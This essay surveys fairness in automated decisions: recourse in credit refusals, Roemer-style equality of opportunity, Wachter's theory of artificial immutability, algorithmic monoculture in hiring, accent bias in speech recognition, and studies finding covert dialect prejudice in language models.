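Telling people why a lender refused them does not always show them how to get approved. American law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit, and many choose these reasons with software that ranks features by their contribution to the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which none of the four top-ranked features could help the applicant. Some, like age, were immutable, and changing any one of the others alone would not have led to approval. The ranking left out monthly income and the number of credit lines, the only two features that could have led to approval if changed alone.

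One proposal is that letters explaining a decision should list the features most likely to change the outcome. This would be better advice, but a letter that omitted age could hide evidence of age discrimination, which such letters are partly meant to reveal. Applicants probably need both this list and a list of the features that most affected the decision.

### Roemer's comparison of effort

Recourse starts from each applicant's current position, however they reached it. Olga and Ingrid have both saved $4,000, but this may have been harder for Ingrid if jobs in her district pay less. The economist John Roemer's model of equality of opportunity takes such differences into account, and *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies it to classifiers.

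The model divides everything that affects a person's outcome into circumstances, for which she is not accountable, and effort, for which she is. "Effort" is a technical term here and can include anything that society decides to hold people accountable for. This is the division that luck egalitarians make between luck and choice. Roemer's addition is to measure effort by a person's rank among people in the same circumstances. His condition for equal opportunity, in the form that Heidari and colleagues use, is:

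*F*(*u* | *c*, *π*) = *F*(*u* | *c*′, *π*), for every rank *π* and any two circumstances *c* and *c*′

*F* is the distribution of outcomes *u* that a policy produces, and *π* is a person's effort rank within her own group, from 0 to 1. The condition requires people at the same rank to have the same prospects, whatever their group.

To apply it to the lender, suppose that living in the district is a circumstance and saving is effort. Three applicants live on each side of the boundary, and all six have degrees.

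| Rank within group | Outside: savings, score and result | Inside: savings, score and result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | $12,000, 8, approved | $6,000, 4, refused |
| Middle | $8,000, 6, approved | $4,000, 3, refused |
| Lowest | $4,000, 4, refused | $2,000, 2, refused |

The policy fails the condition at the highest and middle ranks. The lender could meet it by keeping its formula and approving people inside the district who score at least 3, so that the top two savers in each group are approved. Dropping the district penalty would not be enough, because scores inside the district would rise only to 5, 4 and 3.

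But under this policy, the lender would approve someone like Ingrid and refuse someone like Olga, even though both have a degree and $4,000. Heidari and colleagues accept a similar result in their example, where Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. A rule based on the absolute amount of effort, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls, gives Alice and Bob equal job prospects. Roemer's rule gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their sex, so Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice.

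Roemer defends the model on the grounds that no individual is accountable for how effort is distributed across her group, so a borrower is not accountable for the fact that people in her district typically save half as much. The argument is persuasive if the two groups would save equally in equal conditions, but the savings data alone cannot confirm that they would. A lender could also object that $4,000 covers the same number of missed payments wherever the borrower lives. The model therefore seems better suited to sharing out public benefits, such as subsidised loans or training places, than to deciding how much risk a private lender should take.

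### What fairness measures assume about accountability

Computer scientists have proposed many statistical tests of whether a classifier treats groups fairly. Heidari and colleagues show that several of them follow from equality of opportunity, given different assumptions about what people are accountable for. They define a person's advantage as:

*u* = *a* − *d*

Here *a* is what the person actually gets from the prediction, and *d* is what she should get, given the things she is accountable for. A classifier is fair if people with equal claims have the same prospect of advantage, whatever their circumstances. Each choice of *a* and *d* produces a different test of fairness.

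| Test | What must be equal across groups | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share approved | Everyone has an equal claim to approval |
| Equality of odds | The share approved among those who would repay, and among those who would not | People's claims depend on whether they would really repay |
| Accuracy parity | The share of correct predictions | Everyone has an equal claim, and helpful and harmful errors count the same |
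| Predictive value parity | The share who would repay among those approved, and among those refused | People are accountable for their predicted risk |

The first three tests use the absolute version of effort that Heidari and colleagues take from Rawls. Predictive value parity needs Roemer's version, because that version lets a person's effort depend on the classifier's prediction. The law sometimes makes the assumption behind predictive value parity, though it may look odd. For example, drunk drivers who pose the same risk face the same punishment for drunk driving, although only a few of them crash.

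Suppose that 100 people outside the district and 100 inside it apply for loans, and that 60 of those outside and 40 of those inside would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves everyone who would repay and no one else. The lender passes every test except statistical parity, which it fails because it approves 60% of the applicants outside the district and 40% of those inside.

To achieve statistical parity, the lender could approve 50 people from each group. It would turn away 10 good borrowers outside the district and lend to 10 people inside it who will default. This breaks equality of odds, because the lender approves 83% of the good borrowers outside and all of those inside. It also breaks predictive value parity, since everyone approved outside repays but only 80% of those approved inside do. Accuracy parity still holds, with 10 mistakes in each group, even though the lender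 wrongly denies loans in one group and wrongly grants them in the other. Heidari and colleagues criticise accuracy parity for ignoring this difference.

Which policy is fairer depends partly on why fewer people in the district would repay. If a large employer has closed, using equality of odds means holding residents accountable for losing their jobs. Heidari and colleagues warn that actual outcomes can reflect past injustice in this way. Proofs show that several of these tests generally cannot all be satisfied at once, and Heidari and colleagues interpret this as a moral conflict between incompatible views of accountability. Their interpretation can help a lender understand its options, but it does not settle which one to choose.

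### Who decides whether a home address can change?

Tests for recourse need a list of changeable features, and Roemer's model needs a list of circumstances, but the mathematics doesn't determine either list. Roemer suggested that societies should decide democratically what counts as a circumstance, while Heidari and colleagues leave the decision to experts and the people affected. They mention postcode as something for which a person might not be accountable.

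Developers often decide which features count as changeable when they prepare the data. Ustun and colleagues, for instance, say that a model should not treat marital status as something to change, although people marry and divorce. This amounts to extended immutability, and the label "immutable" can hide the moral judgment just as it does in court. Ingrid has recourse if the developer marks her district as changeable, because she can move and save another $4,000, but she has none if the developer marks it as immutable.

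Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that postcodes are effectively immutable for poorer families in the United States. Many cannot afford to move to a better area, and landlords often refuse the government housing vouchers that would let others pay the rent. In 2020, only 15 states banned housing discrimination based on source of income. Money is not the only obstacle. According to research that Saxena and colleagues cite, Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tend to live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as those of white families earning $30,000 or less.

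Although a home address can technically be changed, these families have no practical way to change theirs. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly about band members who could not easily move back to a reserve. A developer who uses the same list of changeable features for every applicant cannot account for those who are unable to change a listed feature.

Ingrid's case also shows why it is misleading to consider possible changes one at a time. Suppose she could move after all, but moving would cost $1,000. She can save at most $8,000, so moving would leave her with $7,000 and a score of 5.5. She could move or have $8,000 in savings, but not both.

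In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such personal limits matter. They used partly artificial loan data in which anyone could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan period. For each applicant, they randomly blocked changes to some of these features, then searched for realistic changes that would lead to approval.

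| Features each person could change | Share with recourse |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

These figures show that an audit can find recourse for nearly everyone if it assumes that everyone can change the features that some people can. They cannot be used to estimate how many real applicants lack recourse, because the researchers chose the blocked features at random. In a further simulation, white applicants could usually change their income and savings, while most others could change only the amount and length of the loan. Race affected nothing else in the data, yet non-white applicants faced harder and less realistic changes. The researchers built this inequality into the simulation, so it is not evidence that the inequality exists, but an audit that used one list of changeable features for everyone would have missed it.

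Budde and colleagues suggest asking applicants which features they can change before recommending anything. This would have spared Ingrid the advice to move, but it would not have got her a loan. The researchers also warn that people may take the blame for not following advice they could never have followed. If public bodies began to help those with the fewest options, applicants would have a reason to overstate how little they can change.

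Home address is also a proxy for race in many places, partly because American lenders and insurers once practised redlining, refusing to serve whole neighbourhoods because of the race of the people who lived there. Saxena and colleagues cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than drivers with the same risk in mostly white ones. A test for recourse can miss this disparity. If moving were free, Ingrid and all her neighbours would have recourse, but the penalty could still fall almost wholly on people of one race.

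Removing the address from the data does not fully solve the problem, because other features may carry the same information and location can be relevant for legitimate reasons, such as local crime rates. Grouping people by address requires someone to draw the boundaries, and geographers have known since the 1930s that the same households can show different patterns when researchers group them into larger areas or move the lines. Roemer's model would also require ranking people within each area, and with thousands of postcodes, some groups would be too small for the ranks to mean much.

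Cheon and colleagues suggest in *Responsiveness Verification* that when people disagree about what is changeable, auditors should repeat the test under each view. If a person has no recourse under any of them, the disagreement doesn't matter. Ingrid has recourse if moving is free, but not if she has to pay for it from her savings or cannot move at all. The auditors would need to settle only whether she could move without paying, not whether an address is immutable in general.

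Even a careful test of this kind begins after the lender has chosen its formula. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises this as a limit of recourse research, which usually accepts the target that others have set and asks how a person could reach it. For Ingrid, it may be more useful to ask whether the lender has a good reason for the district penalty. Without the penalty, she would need $8,000 in savings, the same as Olga, and could get the loan without moving.

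## Can an algorithm make a changeable trait unavoidable in practice?

Ingrid at least knows what counts against her. Suppose another lender marks applicants down for using a certain web browser and tells nobody. Ingrid could switch browsers in a few minutes and get the loan, so she has recourse in the technical sense, but she has no way of finding this out. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) calls a trait like this artificially immutable. People could change it in principle, but the way software uses it leaves them no practical control over the result.

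### Dog owners and mouse movements

Software can sort people into groups that anyone would understand but the law does not protect, such as dog owners, gamblers or video game players. It can also sort them by features that nobody can interpret, such as patterns of mouse movement or individual pixels in a photograph. Sometimes each feature is easy to understand, such as how often a person uses a certain word online, but the groups are not. If a program divides people by the frequency of many words at once, there may be no ordinary way to describe either group.

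Wachter calls all of these "algorithmic groups". She sets aside groups that correlate with race, sex or another protected ground, because the existing rules on proxies can deal with them. In some of her examples, Dutch insurers charged more for certain flat numbers with a letter, such as 4A, and lenders judged applicants by how fast they scrolled through a website or whether they used capital letters on a form.

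Dog owners fail nearly every test that courts and scholars have used to identify protected grounds. They can give up their dogs, and few people would compare owning a dog with having a religion, so dog owners meet neither the strict nor the extended test of immutability. They have no history of oppression, and hardly anyone looks down on them. Groups based on mouse movements meet the tests even less well, because people who have never heard of these groups cannot look down on them. Such groups may also be short-lived. A program might put someone in one group this month and another the next, so the disadvantage may not follow her from work to housing to education, as racial disadvantage can.

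Arguing that dog ownership is irrelevant to a loan does not help much. Software finds correlations that no human would look for, and if dog owners repay less often, a lender has a commercial reason to care. Wachter adds that private firms generally have no legal duty to decide rationally. A claimant may also have to show that a comparable group fared better, which is hard when nobody can describe her own group. And where the list of protected grounds is closed, as in the EU law that left out obesity, judges are unlikely to add a group such as video gamers.

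Wachter still thinks the law should protect these groups, because they suffer the same harm. Scholars disagree about whether the purpose of discrimination law is equality, liberty or dignity, but she finds that most agree people need access to jobs, loans, housing and education to pursue their plans. A rule that applicants cannot foresee or influence can block that access as effectively as prejudice.

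### Five ways to lose control

Wachter identifies five sources of artificial immutability. One is opacity, which means people don't know how the system sorts them. Ingrid has this problem with the browser.

Vagueness means people get some information, but too little to act on. A bank might tell a customer that it considers his Facebook friends and online behaviour. He could remove any friend in seconds, but he does not know which ones count against him, or whether friends matter more than browsing.

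A third source is instability. Suppose a borrower learns that a lender penalises people who fill in forms without capital letters. He starts using capitals, but by the time he applies, the lender has retrained its model on new data, and capitals no longer help.

Wachter groups involuntariness with invisibility because software often records things people do unintentionally or without noticing. A job applicant in a video interview can control where she looks for a few seconds, but she cannot control every eye movement for half an hour while answering questions. She also would not know which movements to aim for.

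Finally, a trait can be unavoidable in practice because no social concept describes it. A man can move his mouse however he wants, but a program may classify him by a pattern in those movements that no language has a word for. Even if the company using the program gave him the exact rule, as a long list of numbers, he would not know what to do differently.

### Four marks of a good criterion

Wachter proposes that a criterion for important decisions should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable. She calls a criterion empirically coherent if it has a proven or at least intuitive link to what the decision is about. School grades do fairly well as a criterion for university admission because pupils know years ahead that grades will matter and the link with later study is easy to see, although Wachter accepts that grades can reflect racial and gender bias. A secret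 rule that judges loan applicants by their web browser is not transparent, and browser choice is only correlated with repayment.

Wachter wants courts and legislators to treat algorithmic groups as immutable in practice, which would bring them within discrimination law. She combines this with the "right to reasonable inferences" she earlier proposed with Brent Mittelstadt. Before using a system that sorts people into such groups, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for inferences about people, that the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the kind of decision being made, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

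Under this right, the lender might easily show that browsers predict repayment, but it would find it harder to explain why a browser is an acceptable basis for judging a borrower. Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris who heard Wachter present the theory in November 2022, drew the same distinction. He wrote that someone's browser might accurately explain why a lender refused her, but it would not be a valid reason for refusing.

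### Secrecy or immutability?

The earlier calculation, in which a person bears either the loss from a classification or the burden of escaping it, shows what Wachter's theory gets right. Suppose a refusal would be a burden of 10 to an applicant, and changing her browser a burden of 1. If she knows the lender penalises her browser, she can change it and bear only 1. If she knows only that the lender penalises one of 100 features, each as burdensome to change as her browser, she would have to change all of them to be sure of approval. That would be a burden of 100, so she is better off accepting the refusal and bearing 10. Because she doesn't know which feature matters, she bears the same burden as if she could not change her browser at all.

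But giving people information remedies their ignorance, though it cannot make race changeable. The five sources differ in how much disclosure would help.

| Source | What would restore control |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Naming the feature |
| Vagueness | Explaining which values help, and by how much |
| Instability | Keeping the rule fixed, or giving notice of changes |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | Often nothing, short of dropping the feature |
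| Lack of a social concept | Using a rule that people can understand |

Involuntary behaviour comes closest to being immutable in the ordinary sense, and Wachter relies on it when she argues that transparency is not enough. Telling an applicant that a camera tracks her eye movements does not let her control them. When an algorithm judges applicants by their browser or their use of capital letters, the complaint is mostly about secrecy, and requiring disclosure would address much of it.

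But if the lender disclosed its browser rule, risky borrowers would switch along with everyone else, and the browser would soon stop predicting anything. The lender can keep such a rule useful only by keeping it secret. A rule about income or past repayments can stay useful after disclosure, because borrowers who improve on those measures usually do become safer to lend to. This gives Wachter a better argument against rules like the browser one than the label "immutable" does, because it explains why firms that depend on superficial correlations will resist disclosing them.

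The theory also seems to cover too much. A manager who hires people for being "a good fit" uses a criterion that is opaque, vague and may change with the manager's mood. Wachter regards such subjective judgement as part of an acceptable compromise between applicants and employers, but by her five sources, much human hiring would involve artificially immutable traits. A program that detects cancer from pixels in a scan would involve them too, although no patient wants control over those pixels.

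Wachter answers that she has not tried to settle which uses are justified. She accepts, for instance, that airlines may require pilots to have good eyesight. But this is hard to reconcile with her stronger claim that criteria should rest solely on characteristics within a person's control. She must also rely on the right to reasonable inferences to distinguish the browser from the cancer scan. That right comes from her work on data protection, so using it would not require discrimination law or a new protected group. Clarke's objection to extended immutability applies here too, because the word "immutable" can distract from judging whether the criterion is proper.

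### When many employers use the same software

Deborah Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel argue that an arbitrary criterion does not by itself wrong anyone. If one manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, she is probably hiring badly. But an applicant who complains about this is in effect telling her to serve her own interests more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason she would owe him that. They make exceptions, such as when an employer has advertised different criteria and people have relied on them.

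This conflicts with the earlier judgement that Jonathan could resent a pointless rule about long first names even if only one employer used it. Creel and Hellman may dismiss this complaint too quickly, since Jonathan can object that the employer treated something important to him carelessly, which is close to what Eidelson means by disrespect. But they are surely right that the complaint becomes much more serious when the same rule shuts a person out of most jobs in a sector. The exclusion then needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers may not be justified if it excludes someone almost everywhere.

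*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with one vendor, pymetrics, which screened about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. Employers typically rejected anyone the model did not recommend.

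These features illustrate Wachter's point well. Someone might learn to play differently, but she would not know which way of playing a given model favoured. The vendor also reused each person's results for 330 days, so for most of a year she could not change them even if she knew.

On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have been rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Some people may have applied for unusually selective positions, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's rejection rate and still found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented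 applications to 108 large American firms, which did not all use the same screening system.

However, when the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Since people apply for only a few jobs, they could still be rejected from all of them. In a simulation of wider but still realistic searches, applicants had to try 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

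### Does shared software leave more people out?

An algorithm does not necessarily make a changeable trait unavoidable in practice, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). If three people compete for two jobs, one will end up without work whether or not the employers share a ranking. Shared software may change who is left out, but not how many people are. Separate rankings can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one firm ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cara third, and another ranks them in reverse. Ann and Cara get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ben still loses, because both still rank him second.

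The argument works best when the number of places is fixed. A bank that turns down one borrower does not have to lend to another instead, so a mistake that all banks share could plausibly leave more people without a loan. Counting the unemployed also doesn't answer the complaint of someone who keeps being rejected for a reason she cannot discover.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a version of that complaint, that a single system would leave people unable to improve their prospects. They reply that this describes a caricature, in which the software ranks people only by immutable features, and that a decent system would respond to factors such as education and recent performance. Wachter's theory shows a gap in this reply. Game results and mouse movements can change from year to year, so they aren't strictly immutable, but working hard at one's education may not affect them at all.

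Creel and Hellman's remedy, choosing between models at random, shows how much their concern differs from Wachter's. They point out that several models are often about equally accurate but make different mistakes. For example, two models might each recognise nine of the ten best applicants, with one always missing Alice and the other always missing Juan. If ten employers all use the model that misses Alice, she has no chance with any of them. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all ten will miss her is 1 in 1,024.

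Randomising would end Alice's exclusion but give her no control, and it would make the criterion less predictable, which counts against the criterion on Wachter's list. The better remedy depends on the applicant's problem. An applicant whom the software misjudges needs a second opinion, and randomising provides something like one, but an applicant who could meet a reasonable standard if she knew what it was needs to be told the standard.

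### Groups without a stigma

Some philosophers would say that disadvantaging dog owners, even unfairly, is a different kind of wrong from discriminating against a despised group. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, develops this view from Eidelson's account of the harms of profiling. When police software repeatedly sends officers to Black neighbourhoods, residents feel degraded, and others may take the pattern as support for racist beliefs. People whom a program groups by phone brand and location face no such stereotype and may not know the group exists. Sahlgren concludes that discrimination against them is usually less problematic.

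This plausibly explains why profiling by race is worse, but it does not make the other kind harmless. Sahlgren accepts that a false prediction can set off a series of refusals, as one system's output becomes another's input, and that this wrongs the person whatever group she belongs to. The conclusion also does not follow from the rest of Eidelson's theory. In a passage that Wachter quotes, Eidelson writes that a person can be wronged by disrespect because of her favourite colour or "nearly anything else", whether or not the group is socially important.

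Sahlgren and Wachter disagree most about secrecy. If much of the harm comes from people knowing they have been profiled, hidden profiling does less harm, and Sahlgren admits that it might even be morally neutral in some limited cases. Wachter counts hiding the criterion among the things that take away people's control. She seems closer to the truth about jobs and loans, because an applicant who is rejected for a job or loan still doesn't get it, even if she never learns why.

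### Which laws could help?

The pymetrics data suggest that Wachter may be too confident in saying that algorithmic groups rarely correlate with protected ones in practice. The games did not ask about race, and the vendor tried to remove bias from its models. Across all applications from people who gave their race, the models recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. Some people who lose out because of seemingly meaningless features may therefore have an ordinary claim of indirect discrimination, if they can get the data to prove it.

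In the United States, that route has become less certain. A 2025 executive order put liability for unintended racial effects under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues describe its consequences for employment law as unclear. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of hiring software, but employers have some discretion in deciding whether it applies to them. Official guidance also lets auditors pool data from several employers, which could hide the differences the researchers found when they looked at single positions.

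The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing Wachter's concern. It classes most hiring software as high-risk because of what the software is for, so its duties do not depend on showing that a protected group lost out. An amendment has postponed these duties for employers and vendors from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

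## How do AI systems treat people with different accents and dialects?

An applicant with a strong accent can do badly in an automated interview for two reasons. The software may mistranscribe her words, so that the employer scores an answer she never gave, or it may rate her lower because of how she speaks, even if it transcribes her correctly. Better speech recognition would solve the first problem but could make the second worse, because an accurate transcript preserves more of the dialect features that a biased scoring program penalizes.

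### Counting the errors in a transcript

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the software replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the speaker said. Suppose an applicant says, "I asked my old boss to test the new software," and the transcript reads, "I asked my own boss to the new software too." The software replaced "old" with "own", dropped "test" and added "too". That is three errors in ten words, a rate of 30%. All three errors count equally, although only the missing "test" is likely to hurt her application.

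In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through five leading commercial speech recognition systems. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of Black speakers' samples, but in fewer than 2% of white speakers'. The gap was wider for people who used more African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had trouble mainly with pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

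### Where speech recognition stands now

Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, but not equally for everyone. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine freely available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. In a 200-word interview answer, that is about 17 errors instead of 6.

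The transcription error rate for Black speakers is much lower in the newer figures than in those from 2020, but it is three times the rate for white speakers rather than about twice. The two sets of figures don't measure a trend, because one comes from reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. Even so, the effect on Black applicants depends on whether an employer compares applicants with a fixed standard or with each other. They gain the most from fewer errors if everyone with a readable transcript advances, but if only the ten highest scorers do, they still compete with white applicants whose transcripts contain a third as many errors.

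Another model, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, had error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But both groups would get better transcripts from the Qwen model, even though its error rates were less equal. Choosing the more equal model would therefore help no one, as with Thomsen's cancer program.

Ginjala and colleagues also tested the models on a collection of recordings in which speakers describe their own accents. Indian and African accents were the hardest for every model. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, error rates ranged only from 4.4% to 8.0% across six accent groups. Whisper did much worse with Indian accents, and its largest version did worst.

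| Whisper version | Error rate for Indian accents | Words added per 100 spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 3.2 |
| Medium | 13.2% | 1.5 |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6 |

The largest version made fewer ordinary substitutions than the others, but it added many words nobody had said. Most of these additions were repeated phrases or filler, but about 9% changed the meaning. One speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the transcript read "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". An employer would probably notice a phrase repeated ten times but could mistake a fluent invented sentence for something the applicant said.

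Recording conditions can also widen the gap. Adding moderate background noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and slightly lowered it for Canadian ones. Recording answers in a crowded flat may therefore hurt an applicant with an Indian accent more than one with a Canadian accent. Very severe damage to the audio narrowed the gap, because the models then transcribed everyone poorly.

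### Do newer systems close the gap?

Many developers expect larger models and more data to reduce such differences without special effort. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed reliably over the period in only two sets, and in one of those it had begun to widen again.

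Progress was also less steady for the minority accents. In the most extreme case, which involved people whose English is influenced by the Ugandan language Nkore, the error rate for their speech on one set of sentences was 65 points higher with a 2023 system from Meta than with an earlier version of Whisper. It is not surprising that Meta's system was worse at English, since it was designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, but the gap was much smaller for standard American English.

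Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports addressed accent variety. If a developer makes a system worse at understanding standard American English, the results will show it before release, but a similar decline for Nkore speakers may go unnoticed.

The study probably makes the typical gap look larger than it is, because it singles out the accent with the worst results in each set. It also covers mostly people who speak English as a second language, so it provides little evidence about African American English. Qwen3-ASR, a later system, has much smaller differences between accents, so the gap is not a fixed feature of the technology. Still, the study undermines the assumption that an employer can solve the problem by buying the newest system.

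### Which features of speech cause errors?

An average error rate doesn't show which features of speech cause the software's errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines a feature of pronunciation and a feature of grammar separately. In pronunciation, speakers may simplify a pair of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". In grammar, they can say "She happy" where standard English has "She is happy". Linguists regard both features as following regular rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is" and "are" but not "was" or "were".

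Mojarad and Tang ran 10,036 utterances from 223 Black speakers through five speech recognition models. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while simplifying consonants mostly caused errors in the word where it happened. When both occurred together, their effects added up. If one feature caused 1 extra error per 100 words and the other caused 4, an utterance with both would have about 5. Mojarad and Tang had thought that one mistake might deprive the software of the context it needed to avoid the next, which would have made the total higher than 5. They found no sign of this, though they could not rule out a moderate effect.

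Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. In the Qwen results, too, accuracy improved for everyone but a large relative gap remained. More than a third of the utterances came from interviews recorded in the 1960s, so the effects might be different for speakers today.

Consonant simplification occurs in African American English and in other dialects, including those of some white Southerners. A system that misrecognizes it can still discriminate indirectly against Black speakers, even without any information about race.

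Error rates can show that a tool works worse for one group than for another. They don't show how many people lost jobs as a result, which depends on how the employer uses the transcripts. They also don't show that the treatment is wrong because accents are hard to change. An employer learns nothing useful from a garbled transcript, so it is improper to require applicants to speak in a way the software understands, even if they can. An applicant who can't speak that way has a stronger complaint.

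### The matched guise method

Since 1960, linguists have used the matched guise technique to test whether people judge speakers by their dialect. In the classic version, one bilingual person records the same message in two languages or dialects, and listeners who believe they are hearing two people rate each one's intelligence, honesty and other traits. Because the speaker and message are the same, any difference in the ratings must come from the way of speaking.

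Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular word. For a word *x*, the comparison is:

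association = average of log [ *p*(*x* | African American English) / *p*(*x* | standard English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African American English version of a tweet and 0.001 after the other version, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model links the word more closely with African American English. If the probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero. The researchers also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently may also talk about different things. The two methods gave similar results.

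Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". They also compared the results with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes going back to 1933. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the stereotypes in the 1933 survey and more negative than those in any of the surveys.

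### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The researchers then asked the models to match the writers of the tweets with occupations. On average, the models were slightly less likely to link speakers of African American English with any job. The jobs they linked most with standard English included psychologist, professor and economist, while those they linked most with African American English included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of a job's association with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in job prestige. Another stereotype may account for some of the rest, since the models also linked the dialect with singers, musicians and comedians.

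In a further experiment, the models had to decide imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a murderer to death instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The death sentence rate was about 5 percentage points higher for speakers of African American English, or roughly one-fifth more death sentences. The difference appeared in every model except the base version of T5, though larger versions of T5 did show it. These percentages do not predict what would happen in a real trial, because the models had only a tweet to judge from and may rely on dialect much less when given a full case file. But the paired tweets had the same meaning, so the change of dialect must have caused the change in the decision.

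### What human feedback changed

Developers often train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from producing offensive ones. Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of this training by comparing GPT-3, which did not have it, with GPT-3.5, which did. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the model received | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
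|---|---|---|
| A question about African Americans by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Overt stereotypes about Black people were much more positive in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, than in GPT-3. Covert stereotypes, which appeared only in response to the dialect, hardly changed, and the small difference could be due to chance. The models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of feedback. But feedback is a plausible explanation, because raters can easily spot an insult aimed at Black people but cannot tell from a single answer that it would have been kinder if the question had been in standard English.

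Larger models processed African American English better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. An employer who tests a hiring tool by asking it about Black applicants could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no racial bias and use it to score applicants' transcripts.

The experiments measure a model's word probabilities, which cannot show whether immutability matters morally. Some speakers of African American English can switch to standard English at will, and others cannot. If a person from each group writes the same sentence, the model penalises them equally, because it has no information about what else they could have written. Whether the person who cannot switch has the stronger complaint is a question about fairness.

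### Tests since 2024

The models Hofmann and colleagues tested are all old now. Later studies have extended the work, but not all of them measure the same thing.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui and colleagues compared sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German. The models associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and made decisions about them that reflected those associations. Naming the dialect produced more bias than using it, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found for African Americans. One possible reason is that developers have worked to remove open hostility towards racial groups but have paid less attention to German dialect speakers. The result also suggests that racism alone does not explain dialect prejudice in these systems.

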